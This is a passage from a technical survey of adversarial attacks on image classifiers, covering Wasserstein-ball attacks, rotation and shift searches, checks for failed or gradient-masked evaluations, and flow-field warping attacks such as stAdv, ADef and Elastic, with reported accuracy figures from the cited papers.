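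The searches being compared also need the same amount of computation. Cinà and colleagues count every forward and backward pass through the network and give each attack the same limit. Scionis and colleagues combined minimum-norm attacks for $L_2$ and limited the combination to 4,000 passes. It matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. These figures are for pixel norms, but passes can be counted the same way in searches over angles or colours.

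Sometimes a penalty is the only easy way to enforce a limit. One line of code can move an angle back into its range, but there is no simple formula for bringing a flow field back within a smoothness limit, or an image back within a limit on a perceptual distance that a neural network computes.

### A ball that is hard to project onto

The Wasserstein ball shows how much can go wrong when projection is difficult. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat brightness as a mass that the attacker may move around the picture. They first scale the image so that its values add up to 1. A transport plan $\Pi$ is a table in which $\Pi_{ij}$ is the amount of brightness that goes from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between the two. The Wasserstein distance between two images is the cost of the cheapest plan:

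$$d_W(x, x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{ij} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad \Pi \mathbf{1} = x, \;\; \Pi^\top \mathbf{1} = x'.$$

The two conditions require the plan to start from the original image and end at the altered one. A radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two pixels.

Wong and colleagues chose this distance because it treats shifts, rotations and distortions as small. It does so compared with pixel norms, but the radii in use are smaller still. Apart from effects at the border, shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel gives a distance of exactly 1, because the centre of mass moves by one pixel under every transport plan. A ball of radius 0.1 therefore excludes even a one-pixel shift.

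To run PGD in this ball, the attacker has to find the allowed image $z$ nearest to the point $w$ that a gradient step has reached:

$$\min_{z,\; \Pi \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w - z\|_2^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \Pi \mathbf{1} = x, \;\; \Pi^\top \mathbf{1} = z, \;\; \sum_{ij} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \le \varepsilon.$$

After every gradient step, the attacker has to solve a separate optimisation problem, whereas in an $L_\infty$ ball they only have to clip some numbers. For one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture, with 1,024 pixels, the table $\Pi$ has over a million entries.

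Wong and colleagues made the problem manageable by adding a term, $\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{ij} \Pi_{ij} \log \Pi_{ij}$, that favours plans spread over many routes. The best plan then has the form $\Pi_{ij} = u_i \, e^{-\psi C_{ij} - 1} \, v_j$, so the million unknowns reduce to one multiplier per row, one per column and a penalty $\psi$ on distance. Their algorithm, projected Sinkhorn, rescales the rows to match the original image, rescales the columns to match the projected one, adjusts $\psi$ to bring the total distance into line with the limit, and repeats until the values converge. They also allowed brightness to move only within a 5 by 5 neighbourhood, which leaves 25 destinations per pixel. With a radius of 0.1, the attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 76%.

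The approximation was poor. Wong and colleagues had noted that its output always lies inside the ball, so every success obeys the limit. But the output can lie much too far inside, as Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) showed in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*. They took two random vectors 0.797 apart and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. The result should have been exactly 0.5 from the center, but projected Sinkhorn put it between 0.27 and 0.44 away, depending on the strength of the extra term. With a radius of 1, the point was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the algorithm pulled it in to between 0.36 and 0.56. In an attack this happens after every step, so a search with small steps never gets far from the original image.

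Wu and colleagues replaced the approximation with an exact projection and searched over transport plans directly. For a fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ on distance, the problem splits into one small problem per row, each solved by a standard sorting method. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the resulting plan exceeds the distance limit and lowers it if the plan falls below the limit. It halves the interval of possible $\lambda$ values each round and usually needs 15 rounds. This search works reliably because the projection problem is convex, unlike the attack on the network as a whole.

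At a radius of 0.005, a twentieth of the earlier one, the exact method reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network to 3.4%. Projected Sinkhorn reduced it only to 85.7% with Wong and colleagues' setting, and to 65.6% with the best setting that didn't cause numerical errors.

Clipping pixel values caused a second problem. Moving brightness onto a nearly white pixel can push its value above 1. Clipping it back removes brightness, so the altered image no longer has the same total as the original, and no transport plan connects the two. Wu and colleagues added a final repair step that keeps pixel values in range and the image within budget. This weakened their attack on MNIST, where many pixels are already white. At a radius of 0.1, the classifier's accuracy rose from 42.6% to 63.4%. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) found that without a repair,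 clipping left the images from their strengthened attack 50% over budget on average and sometimes more than 200% over. The original attack rarely exceeded the budget because it often used less than half of it, which had hidden the clipping problem.

Hu and colleagues also found a flaw in the definition itself. The distance compares images only after scaling their pixel values to sum to 1, so darkening a picture leaves the distance at zero. Wong and colleagues had trained an MNIST network to resist Wasserstein attacks, but dividing every pixel value by 30 made it misclassify 86% of the test set. Hu and colleagues fixed this by requiring the same total brightness before and after. They then attacked the corresponding CIFAR-10 network within the corrected set and found that it had learned to resist little more than the weak search used in its training. At a radius where the old attack left 82%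 accuracy, longer steps reduced it to 55%, and following the gradient itself instead of only its signs reduced it to 20%.

### Rotations and shifts

With Wasserstein balls, a better gradient attack solved the problem. That did not work for Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, who allowed the attacker only to turn a picture and slide it. Measured from the centre of the image, the pixel at $(u, v)$ moves to $(u', v')$, where

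$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + t_u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + t_v.$$

The attacker chooses a rotation angle $\theta$ of up to 30 degrees in either direction and two shifts, $t_u$ and $t_v$, of up to roughly 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. Areas left empty become black. Blending neighbouring pixels makes the transformation differentiable, so the general recipe applies.

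Engstrom and colleagues compared three searches. The gradient search started from a random setting and took 200 steps, each 1% of a parameter's range. Worst-of-10 tried ten random settings and kept the most damaging. Grid search tried every combination of five values for each of the two shifts and 31 angles, or $5 \times 5 \times 31 = 775$ settings. Such a grid is feasible for three parameters but not for 3,072 separate pixel values. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under each search and under a single random setting.

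| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random setting | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid of 775 settings | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient search started from a single random guess and, after 200 steps, did about as well as that guess alone, so the steps seem to have achieved almost nothing. Someone who ran only the gradient search would have reported a robust accuracy of 63% for a CIFAR-10 network whose true figure is below 3%.

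To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for individual pictures. Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD on pixels usually ends at similar losses wherever it starts. For rotations and shifts, however, the loss surface has many separate peaks, most of them low, and a search that only goes uphill stops at the nearest one. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that cause errors also don't form one continuous range, so a network may misclassify a picture at 8 degrees, classify it correctly at 12 and misclassify it again at 20.

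Part of the reason may be that the gradient reflects only differences between immediate neighbours, while turning a CIFAR-10 picture by 30 degrees moves a pixel in the middle of an edge by about 8 pixels, according to the shift formula above. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the small number of parameters also contributes. A search over thousands of pixel values that gets stuck in one direction can usually still make progress in another, but a search over three parameters has few other directions to try.

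Two follow-up checks support the grid results. Turning a picture can push its corners out of the frame, so the networks might have failed because information was missing. Engstrom and colleagues therefore put each picture on a larger black canvas, retrained the networks and repeated the test. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy still fell to 6.6%. The grid might also have been too coarse. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, tried 7,500 settings instead of 775, and the accuracy of one hardened CIFAR-10 network fell from 70.4% to 68.3%. The coarser grid is therefore a good approximation, but it still gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

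Robustness to pixel changes did not extend to rotations and shifts. The accuracy of an MNIST network adversarially trained against $L_\infty$ changes fell to 1.2% on the grid, compared with 26% for the ordinary network. When Engstrom and colleagues applied pixel changes on top of rotations and shifts, the total loss of accuracy was roughly the sum of the two separate losses.

They then tried two ways to harden the networks. The first, adversarial training, needs a strong and fast attack, and using the full grid would have made training hundreds of times slower. They used worst-of-10 instead, which draws ten random settings per picture at each step and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. The second defence, voting, is applied after training. The classifier labels several random versions of each incoming picture, turned by up to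 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of its size, and outputs the most frequent label. The accuracies below, in per cent, were measured against the grid attack, for networks trained on the same range of changes that the attacker could use.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Training on random rotations and shifts | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
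| Worst-of-10 training and voting | 97.0 | 77.3 | 56.5 |

Training on a slightly wider range, up to 40 degrees, raised the combined result on CIFAR-10 to 81.5%. On MNIST, voting alone lowered the ordinary network's score from 26% to 18.8%. Voting also makes scores harder to interpret, because a classifier that draws random numbers can fail on a picture once and pass the next time.

Worst-of-10 training lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images by about one point and did not lower the ImageNet network's, whereas adversarial training against $L_\infty$ changes lowered the CIFAR-10 network's by about 12 points. As a possible explanation, Yang and colleagues proved that with unlimited data there need be no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, provided that all the turned and shifted versions of a picture have the same label. They also added a training penalty for differences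 between the network's outputs on the original picture and its altered version, which raised the grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 77.5%.

Yang and colleagues' experiments also show that a weak search can produce useful training images, even though accuracy against it is not a reliable measure of robustness. They trained one CIFAR-10 network on images from a gradient search over angle and shifts. It scored 69.7% on the grid, nearly as high as with worst-of-10 training, but 89.9% when tested with the same kind of gradient search.

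### Signs of a failed search

A grid gives the tester a nearly correct answer to compare with the search's result. Most families of changes have too many parameters for a grid, so the tester has to look for signs of failure in the search itself. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns the known faults into six automatic checks. The tester runs the first two before the full attack, and they need only about ten images.

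| What to check | Alarm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | It is zero, or computing it causes an error | Attack the logits, or replace the derivative of the faulty part |
| Smoothness | The loss varies by 10% or more on average within an $L_2$ distance of 0.001 | Average over many random variations |
| Result returned | The search passed through an error but returned another image | Keep the best image found |
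| Convergence | At least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Stand-in model | The image fools the stand-in but not the real classifier | Attack the complete defence |
| Unlimited budget | The search fails even with no size limit | Change the loss |

Most of these faults are forms of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient that the attacker computes is missing or misleading. Gradient masking can happen by accident. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i - 1$ for the correct class and $p_i$ for the others. If a network is so confident that the computer rounds its probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, all these derivatives are zero and PGD cannot move. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine-learning systems for reading votes, reports this problem in ordinary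 trained networks and avoids it by using a loss based on differences between logits. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had already broken, fails in the same way. When Pintor and colleagues tested it using logits instead of probabilities, robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1%.

In other cases a defence includes a step without a usable derivative. One defence compressed each picture as a JPEG before classifying it. Its designers attacked the network without the compression, then tried the resulting images on the full system. This was a transfer attack from a stand-in, though they thought they were testing a white-box attacker. In Pintor and colleagues' version of the test, the defence kept 74% accuracy under this attack. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) fixes the problem by running the real compression on the forward pass and treating its output as equal to its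 input on the backward pass. With BPDA and a loss that pushed for confident errors, accuracy fell to 1%.

A gradient can also exist but be useless for guiding the search. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the picture make the outputs jump. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated a smoother gradient by measuring how the loss changed under 20,000 small random perturbations. This attack cut the defence's accuracy from 50% to 0.16%, lower than with adversarial training alone. For defences that are themselves random, the equivalent remedy is expectation over transformation, which averages the loss over many runs.

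One direct check compares the gradient with the actual change in the loss. For a random direction $v$ and a small step $\eta$, the two sides of

$$v^\top \nabla_x L \;\approx\; \frac{L(x + \eta v) - L(x - \eta v)}{2\eta}$$

should agree. *DRIFT* (2025) applies this to a defence with ten random directions per image and three step sizes from 0.01 to 0.0001. The mismatch stayed below about 0.04 in 95% of cases, while the typical gradient had a length of 1.67. Such agreement is good evidence against masking, but it is only local. The gradients in the rotation study would probably pass too, since nothing in that set-up hides them, and the search still failed.

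A cruder check is to replace the gradient with random noise and see whether the attack works about as well. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress an image to remove adversarial changes. Against one of them, random noise gave comparable results, so the gradient had contributed little and the defence's apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

A search that is too short is easier to recognise and fix. One defence, an ensemble of several networks, was originally tested with ten steps of PGD. Its robust accuracy was 48% after ten steps and zero after 100. A search from a single starting point can also miss successful attacks. Restarting from several random points and keeping the classifier's worst result on each image reduces this risk. Pintor and colleagues also found that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the last image of the search, even when an earlier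 one had already fooled the classifier. When they retested a defence based on random image transformations, this alone hid successful attacks on 33% of the images.

A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, so if transferred images do more damage, the white-box search has failed. *Fluently Lying* (2026) applies this test to an object detector and finds, as expected, that transfer has almost no effect while the white-box attack has a strong one. Another warning sign is random search finding more errors than gradient attacks, and *RobustBench* flags a model when this happens in AutoAttack. This can happen without gradient masking. For rotations, the gradients were correct and the loss surface was the problem, so repairing the gradients would not have helped. In that case, the remedy is to use random or grid search, and to count an image as robust only if it survives every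 search.

Accuracy should also fall as the budget grows. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. Yet one defence based on error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that budget. Tramèr and colleagues removed some operations that garbled the gradient and reduced the defence's accuracy to 5% with a budget of only about 8/255.

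This last check needs care outside norm balls. With no limit on pixel changes, the attacker can reach pictures of every class, so an attack that still fails must have a faulty search. An attack with no limit on rotation can fail even if the search works, because no angle turns a cat into a dog and a classifier could in principle be right at every angle. The tester can instead take a setting that a random search has shown to cause an error, start the gradient search a little way off, and see whether it reaches that setting.

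A search can also fail because it maximises the wrong loss. One defence adds noise to each picture and rejects it if the logits change more or less than they would for an ordinary picture. However well standard attacks maximised their loss, they produced images that were too sensitive to noise or not sensitive enough. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an unaltered picture from another class and searched for a change that would give the attacked picture the same logits. This reduced accuracy to 17%, and averaging over the noise reduced it to zero. They broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against attacks designed for them, and concluded that designing such attacks can't be fully automated.

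Pintor and colleagues automated much of the diagnosis, but warn that a better search may exist even when no alarm goes off, just as software that passes its tests may still have bugs. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, finds that no single procedure yet covers fixed, randomised and multimodal systems together. Its recent cases include defences that clean each picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Evaluations of these defences had computed the gradient through the generator incorrectly.

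## Moving pixels with a flow field

A rotation or shift moves every pixel by one rule, so the attacker has only three numbers to choose. A flow field gives each pixel its own displacement, which takes 2,048 numbers for a CIFAR-10 picture and lets the attacker bend one edge while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. (Normalizing flows and flow matching are generative models, unrelated to flow fields in this sense.) Xiao and colleagues introduced the best-known attack of this kind in 2018 and named it stAdv, for "spatially transformed adversarial examples". A grid search over 2,048 numbers is infeasible, so the attack uses gradients, which work much better here than they did for rotations.

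### From a displacement to a pixel value

For the pixel in column $u$ and row $v$ of the altered image, the flow field holds a displacement $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$, and the software reads the original image at the point $(\hat u, \hat v) = (u + \Delta u, v + \Delta v)$. Reading backwards like this fills every position exactly once. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that pushing each original pixel forward to a new place would leave holes. Because the lookup runs backwards, a displacement to the right fetches a value from the right, so the content of the picture moves left.

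The reading point usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation blends the four pixels around it, with more weight on the nearer ones:

$$x'_i = \sum_{q \in N} x_q \,(1 - |\hat u - u_q|)(1 - |\hat v - v_q|).$$

Here $N$ is the set of four pixels and $(u_q, v_q)$ is the position of pixel $q$. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, its right-hand neighbour has 200, and the two pixels below them have 40 and 80. If the displacement is 0.25 pixels to the right and 0.5 pixels down, the blend is $0.75 \times 100 + 0.25 \times 200 = 125$ along the upper row and $0.75 \times 40 + 0.25 \times 80 = 50$ along the lower row. The reading point lies halfway between the rows, so the new value is the average, 87.5.

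The derivatives come from the same four pixel values. Moving right raises the upper blend by 100 per pixel and the lower one by 40, so the horizontal derivative halfway between the rows is their average, +70. The blend falls from 125 in the upper row to 50 in the lower row, so the vertical derivative is −75 per pixel. Moving another 0.1 pixels to the right would raise the value from 87.5 to 94.5. If all four pixels had the same value, both derivatives would be zero.

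As with shifts, backpropagation multiplies these derivatives by the input gradient. In flat regions of the image the product is zero, however sensitive the classifier is to the pixel values there, so the flow is concentrated at edges. Xiao and colleagues plotted the flow that made a classifier label a handwritten 0 as a 2, and the long displacements lay along the digit's outline. On a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow fell on the bike, whether the target class was goldfish, Maltese dog or tabby cat.

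They took the flow's concentration at edges as a sign that edges matter a great deal to neural networks. That may be true, but the flow is poor evidence for it, because the interpolation would concentrate the flow at edges for almost any differentiable classifier. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, derived the same concentration from the chain rule alone.

An interpolated value always lies between the values of its neighbours, so a warped image never needs the clipping that caused problems with Wasserstein balls. However, interpolation also makes the derivative jump at whole-number positions, where every pixel is read when the flow is zero. For a white line one pixel wide on a black background, moving the reading point either way darkens the line, but the gradient at zero describes only one of the two directions and wrongly implies that the other would brighten it. Starting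 from a small random flow avoids this.

### The stAdv search

Xiao and colleagues used the penalty formulation. With $Z$ for the logits and $t$ for the target class, stAdv looks for the flow field that minimises

$$\max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\Big) \;+\; \tau \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}.$$

The first term is Carlini and Wagner's loss with $\kappa = 0$, which reaches zero once the target class's score equals the highest score among the other classes. The second is the total variation of the flow, summed over every pixel $p$ and its neighbours $N(p)$. The weight $\tau = 0.05$ multiplies this second term, whereas Carlini and Wagner's constant multiplies the loss. Raising $\tau$ therefore makes the warp smoother and the attack weaker.

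If one pixel moves a distance of one pixel while its four neighbours stay put, the total variation is 8, because the sum counts each pair of neighbours twice. At $\tau = 0.05$, this adds a penalty of 0.4 to the loss, as much as a gap of 0.4 between two logits. Splitting a CIFAR-10 image down the middle and moving one half sideways by one pixel adds 3.2.

The search computes gradients through the warp as usual, but the L-BFGS solver chooses each step. It uses the last few gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss surface and choose a better direction than the gradient alone would give, then shortens the step until the total loss falls. The flow has no size limit, so the search needs no projection.

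### The results of 2018

The stAdv attack almost always fooled ordinary networks, succeeding on 99.95% to 100% of images with three MNIST networks and on 99.56% and 98.84% with two CIFAR-10 networks. Pixel attacks do about as well against undefended networks, so the results for adversarially trained networks were more surprising. Xiao and colleagues tried three kinds of adversarial training, each on pixel changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Against these networks, stAdv's success rate ranged from 28% to 50%, while the two pixel attacks never exceeded 23%. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for the networks trained with PGD.

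| Network | One-step attack | Carlini–Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 4.4 | 3.0 | 48.4 |
| MNIST, B | 9.0 | 3.0 | 49.8 |
| MNIST, C | 2.1 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 31.6 |

It matters a great deal whether the attacker computed gradients on the defended networks or made the images on other networks and transferred them. The wording suggests transfer, because Xiao and colleagues write that they generated the examples in the white-box setting and then tested the defences "against these samples", and they name the ordinary networks as the ones they attacked. Their ImageNet illustration certainly used transfer. They altered a picture of a cinema in three ways, each of which made an ordinary network label it "missile", and then tested the three images on an adversarially trained version of that network.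 It labelled the two pixel-attacked images "cinema" and the warped one "missile".

The numbers in the table also suggest that the attacks were transferred from another network. The wide ResNet came from Mądry and colleagues' public code. Their own adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 43.9% of images under a direct one-step attack but only 14.0% under transfer from an ordinarily trained copy. The table's 14.9% and 13.9% are much closer to the transfer figure. This isn't proof, because Xiao and colleagues don't say how they counted images that a defended network already misclassified, or whether the network had to output the target class for an attack to count as a success.

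If the figures come from transfer, they show that warps carry over to defended networks better than pixel changes do. An attacker who can use the defended network's own gradients should do better, so the figures don't show that adversarial training protects half or more of the images from a flow attack. Xiao and colleagues saw this with another defence, which blurs each picture by averaging every 3 by 3 block of pixels. This raised accuracy on ready-made stAdv images back to between 45% and 80%, but when they included the blur in the network under attack, stAdv succeeded nearly every time. The comparison with pixel attacks isn't quite fair either, because those had to stay inside a norm ball while stAdv had no limit.

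### Can people see the warp?

Because stAdv sets no limit on the flow, the case for it depends on whether people notice the changes. Xiao and colleagues made 600 warped photographs that fooled an undefended ImageNet network. They showed each one beside its original for two seconds and asked online workers which looked more realistic. In 2,740 judgements, 93 workers chose the warped picture 47% of the time, give or take about two points. Guessing would have given 50%, so the workers did slightly better than chance, about as well as if they had spotted the warp in 6% of the pairs and guessed in the rest.

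A later study found nearly the opposite. In *SSTA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked more than 20 people whether each image was the same as the original shown beside it. Participants could zoom in and had up to 100 seconds per image. They judged the stAdv images to be altered over 90% of the time.

Both results can be right, because a picture can look realistic and still differ visibly from its original, and 100 seconds with a zoom is a much harsher test than a two-second glance. The warps may also have differed in strength. In Liu and colleagues' runs, stAdv changed pixel values by about ten levels out of 255 (root mean squared error), but they don't state its settings. Xiao and colleagues report theirs inconsistently, giving $\tau = 0.05$ for all experiments but describing in their appendix a search between 0.0005 and 0.05 for the images in the human study. The two-second study is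 more relevant to an attacker under the non-suspicious rule, though neither study asked people about the digits or the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures used for the results on defended networks.

### How to bound a flow

A fair comparison of classifiers needs a hard limit on attack strength, and total variation is poorly suited to setting one. It measures only differences between neighbouring displacements, so it is zero whether the whole picture moves by one pixel or by ten. Mucsányi and colleagues add that a small ball jumping across an otherwise still picture adds little to the total, yet people notice it at once. They also describe stAdv as keeping total variation below a fixed limit, but the attack only penalises it. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, object that a smoothness penalty doesn't correspond to any measurable attack strength and needs a computationally demanding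 solver.

They cap the length of the longest displacement instead. The flow $w$ is valid if $\|w_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon$ for every pixel $i$, and projecting onto this set takes one line of code: shorten any displacement that is too long. PGD then works much as it does on pixels, except that each pixel has a two-part gradient $G_i$. Zhang and Wang replace the sign with a step of fixed length in the gradient's direction:

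$$w_i \leftarrow \Pi\big(w_i + \alpha\, G_i / \|G_i\|_2\big), \qquad \Pi(w_i) = w_i \cdot \min\big(1,\; \varepsilon / \|w_i\|_2\big).$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to 1% of the image width, about 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10. From a random start, twenty gradient steps of 0.15 pixels reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.6% to 0.1%. Gradient steps had achieved almost nothing for rotations, probably in large part because rotations moved pixels much farther.

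Alaifari and colleagues' attack, ADef, also measures the longest displacement but doesn't enforce the cap during the search. Let $g$ be the logit of a rival class minus that of the correct class, so that $g$ is negative while the classifier is right, and let $D_i$ be its derivative with respect to the displacement of pixel $i$. To a linear approximation, the smallest flow in the least-squares sense that brings $g$ up to zero is

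$$w_i = -\,\frac{g}{\sum_j \|D_j\|_2^2}\; D_i.$$

ADef smooths this field with a Gaussian blur, rescales it so that the approximation still reaches zero, warps the image and repeats until the label changes, which took four to seven rounds on average. Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if no pixel had moved more than 3 pixels in total. ADef fooled two ImageNet networks on 98.9% and 99.8% of the images they had classified correctly. The longest displacement in each image averaged about 0.6 pixels, while the largest change in a pixel value averaged nearly 0.2, about twelve times the usual $L_\infty$ limit on ImageNet.

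Capping the displacement doesn't keep the flow smooth, because neighbouring pixels can still move in opposite directions. Zhang and Wang note that their altered pictures look less like the originals as the cap approaches one pixel. Sun, Li and Lin observed in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that flow attacks mostly shuffle pixels locally and leave the overall shape alone. Under a small cap, a flow is in effect a pixel attack whose budget depends on local contrast. Across a sharp black-and-white edge, a shift of 0.3 pixels can change a pixel's value by 77 levels, nearly ten times the usual $L_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10, while in a flat region the value can't change at all.

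The Elastic attack in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) smooths the flow field by blurring it. The attacker chooses a rough field $W$ whose horizontal and vertical parts each stay within $\varepsilon$, blurs it with a Gaussian kernel (standard deviation about 3 pixels for an image 224 pixels wide), and warps the image with the result. Blurring averages the displacements, so they stay within the same limit. After the blur, the horizontal parts of two adjacent displacements can differ by at most about $0.27\varepsilon$, compared with $2\varepsilon$ before.

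The three measures rank the same changes very differently, as these examples on a 224 by 224 picture show.

| Change | Total variation | Longest displacement | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole picture moves 3 pixels sideways | 0 | 3 | Allowed from $\varepsilon = 3$ |
| One pixel moves by 1 pixel, the rest stay | 8 | 1 | Practically impossible |
| All pixels move by 0.3, neighbours in opposite directions | About 120,000 | 0.3 | Practically impossible |

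Elastic is the closest match to what people would call a warp, but smoothness makes attacks harder. Kang and colleagues needed 30 steps for Elastic during adversarial training, but only ten for their other attacks. Alaifari and colleagues measured the effect of smoothness on one ImageNet network. ADef succeeded on 99.1% of images with no blur, 86.7% with a blur of standard deviation 4 pixels, and 67.5% with 8 pixels, while the average longest displacement more than doubled, from 0.53 to 1.17 pixels.

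### Attacking defended classifiers directly

Several groups have since run flow attacks on adversarially trained networks. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) included stAdv among its attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the percentage accuracy under each flow attack. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

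| Attack | Images | Ordinary network | Trained on $L_\infty$ changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang, cap of 0.3 pixels | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 45.6 |
| Zhang and Wang, cap of 0.3 pixels | CIFAR-100 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Zhang and Wang, cap of 0.3 pixels | SVHN | 7.3 | 76.7 |
| stAdv, run by Laidlaw and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| stAdv, run by Laidlaw and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 0.0 | 4.6 |

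On CIFAR-10, networks trained in much the same way keep either 45.6% or 4.8% accuracy, depending on the attack. The main reason is probably the size of the flow. Zhang and Wang found that the accuracy of a PGD-trained network fell steadily as they raised the cap on the flow's size. Kang and colleagues saw the same pattern with Elastic on ImageNet-100, where a network trained on $L_2$ changes seemed to withstand small warps well but failed on large ones. Laidlaw and colleagues say that they used stAdv's "original bounds" on CIFAR-10, which is hard to interpret because stAdv originally had a penalty and no bound.

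Pixel training therefore seems to give some protection against small flows. Sun and colleagues trained networks with increasing numbers of PGD steps on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the photograph dataset Caltech-256. As the number of steps increased, accuracy under a flow attack capped at 0.3 pixels rose steadily, while accuracy under rotations and shifts tended to fall. This would make sense if a small flow mostly changes pixels at the edges. Larger displacements cause pixel changes outside the range that the network trained on.

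ADef fits this picture less well. Alaifari and colleagues ran it directly against two PGD-trained MNIST networks, and it succeeded on only 6.7% and 20.4% of images, despite a generous cap of 3 pixels. The second network had the same architecture as network C in the 2018 results, where stAdv reached 28.1%, apparently by transfer. A direct attack should succeed more often than a transferred one, so either the uncapped stAdv flows were larger or ADef's search was too weak. The published figures aren't enough to tell which. Alaifari and colleagues wanted similar tests on ImageNet before drawing firm conclusions.

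Zhang and Wang's results also show that attacks made against other networks can understate a network's vulnerability. Their best-defended network, trained on pixel changes and flows together, classified 92.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Flows made against an ordinary network reduced this only to 90.4%, so a test using them alone would have made flows look almost harmless. Flows made against a separately trained copy of the defended network reduced it to 85.2%, and flows made against the defended network itself reduced it to 68.0%.

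A pixel test cannot replace a flow test. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the ImageNet-100 images on which an $L_2$ attack succeeded with those on which stAdv succeeded, and found that the two groups only partly overlapped.

### One flow field for many pictures

All these attacks compute a new flow for each picture. In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020) instead looked for a single flow that fools a network on most pictures. An attacker could compute this flow once and then apply it to any picture without further access to the network.

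Zhang and colleagues trained a generator network that turns random numbers into a flow field and, through a second output, a pattern of pixel noise. The software warps each training picture with the flow, adds the noise and runs the target network on the result, and the generator learns to raise the loss over all the pictures. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one badly misclassified picture could dominate the average. They therefore replaced the loss $L$ on each picture with $\log(1 + L)$, which favors fooling the network on many pictures over raising the loss very high on a few.

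For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 pictures and tested on 50,000 others. Flow and noise together changed the label on 97.8% to 99.2% of the test pictures, depending on the network. Noise alone, with the same budget of 0.04 per pixel value, changed 90.6% to 97.1%, so adding the flow gained only one to seven points. On CIFAR-10 it gained one to five. They report results for the flow alone only in charts, which makes it hard to judge how well a universal warp works without noise.

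Their budget also allows larger movements than it seems to. For each of the four neighbour directions, they take the root-mean-square difference between a pixel's displacement and its neighbour's, and they cap the largest of the four at 0.1. They interpret this as letting a pixel move about a tenth of its brightness by one pixel. But as with total variation, uniform shifts don't affect the measure, and small differences can add up. Stretching a 224-pixel-wide picture by 10% keeps every difference at or below 0.1 but moves the far edge by 22 pixels. They report that pictures with straight lines start to look bent above 0.1.

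### Warping in later work

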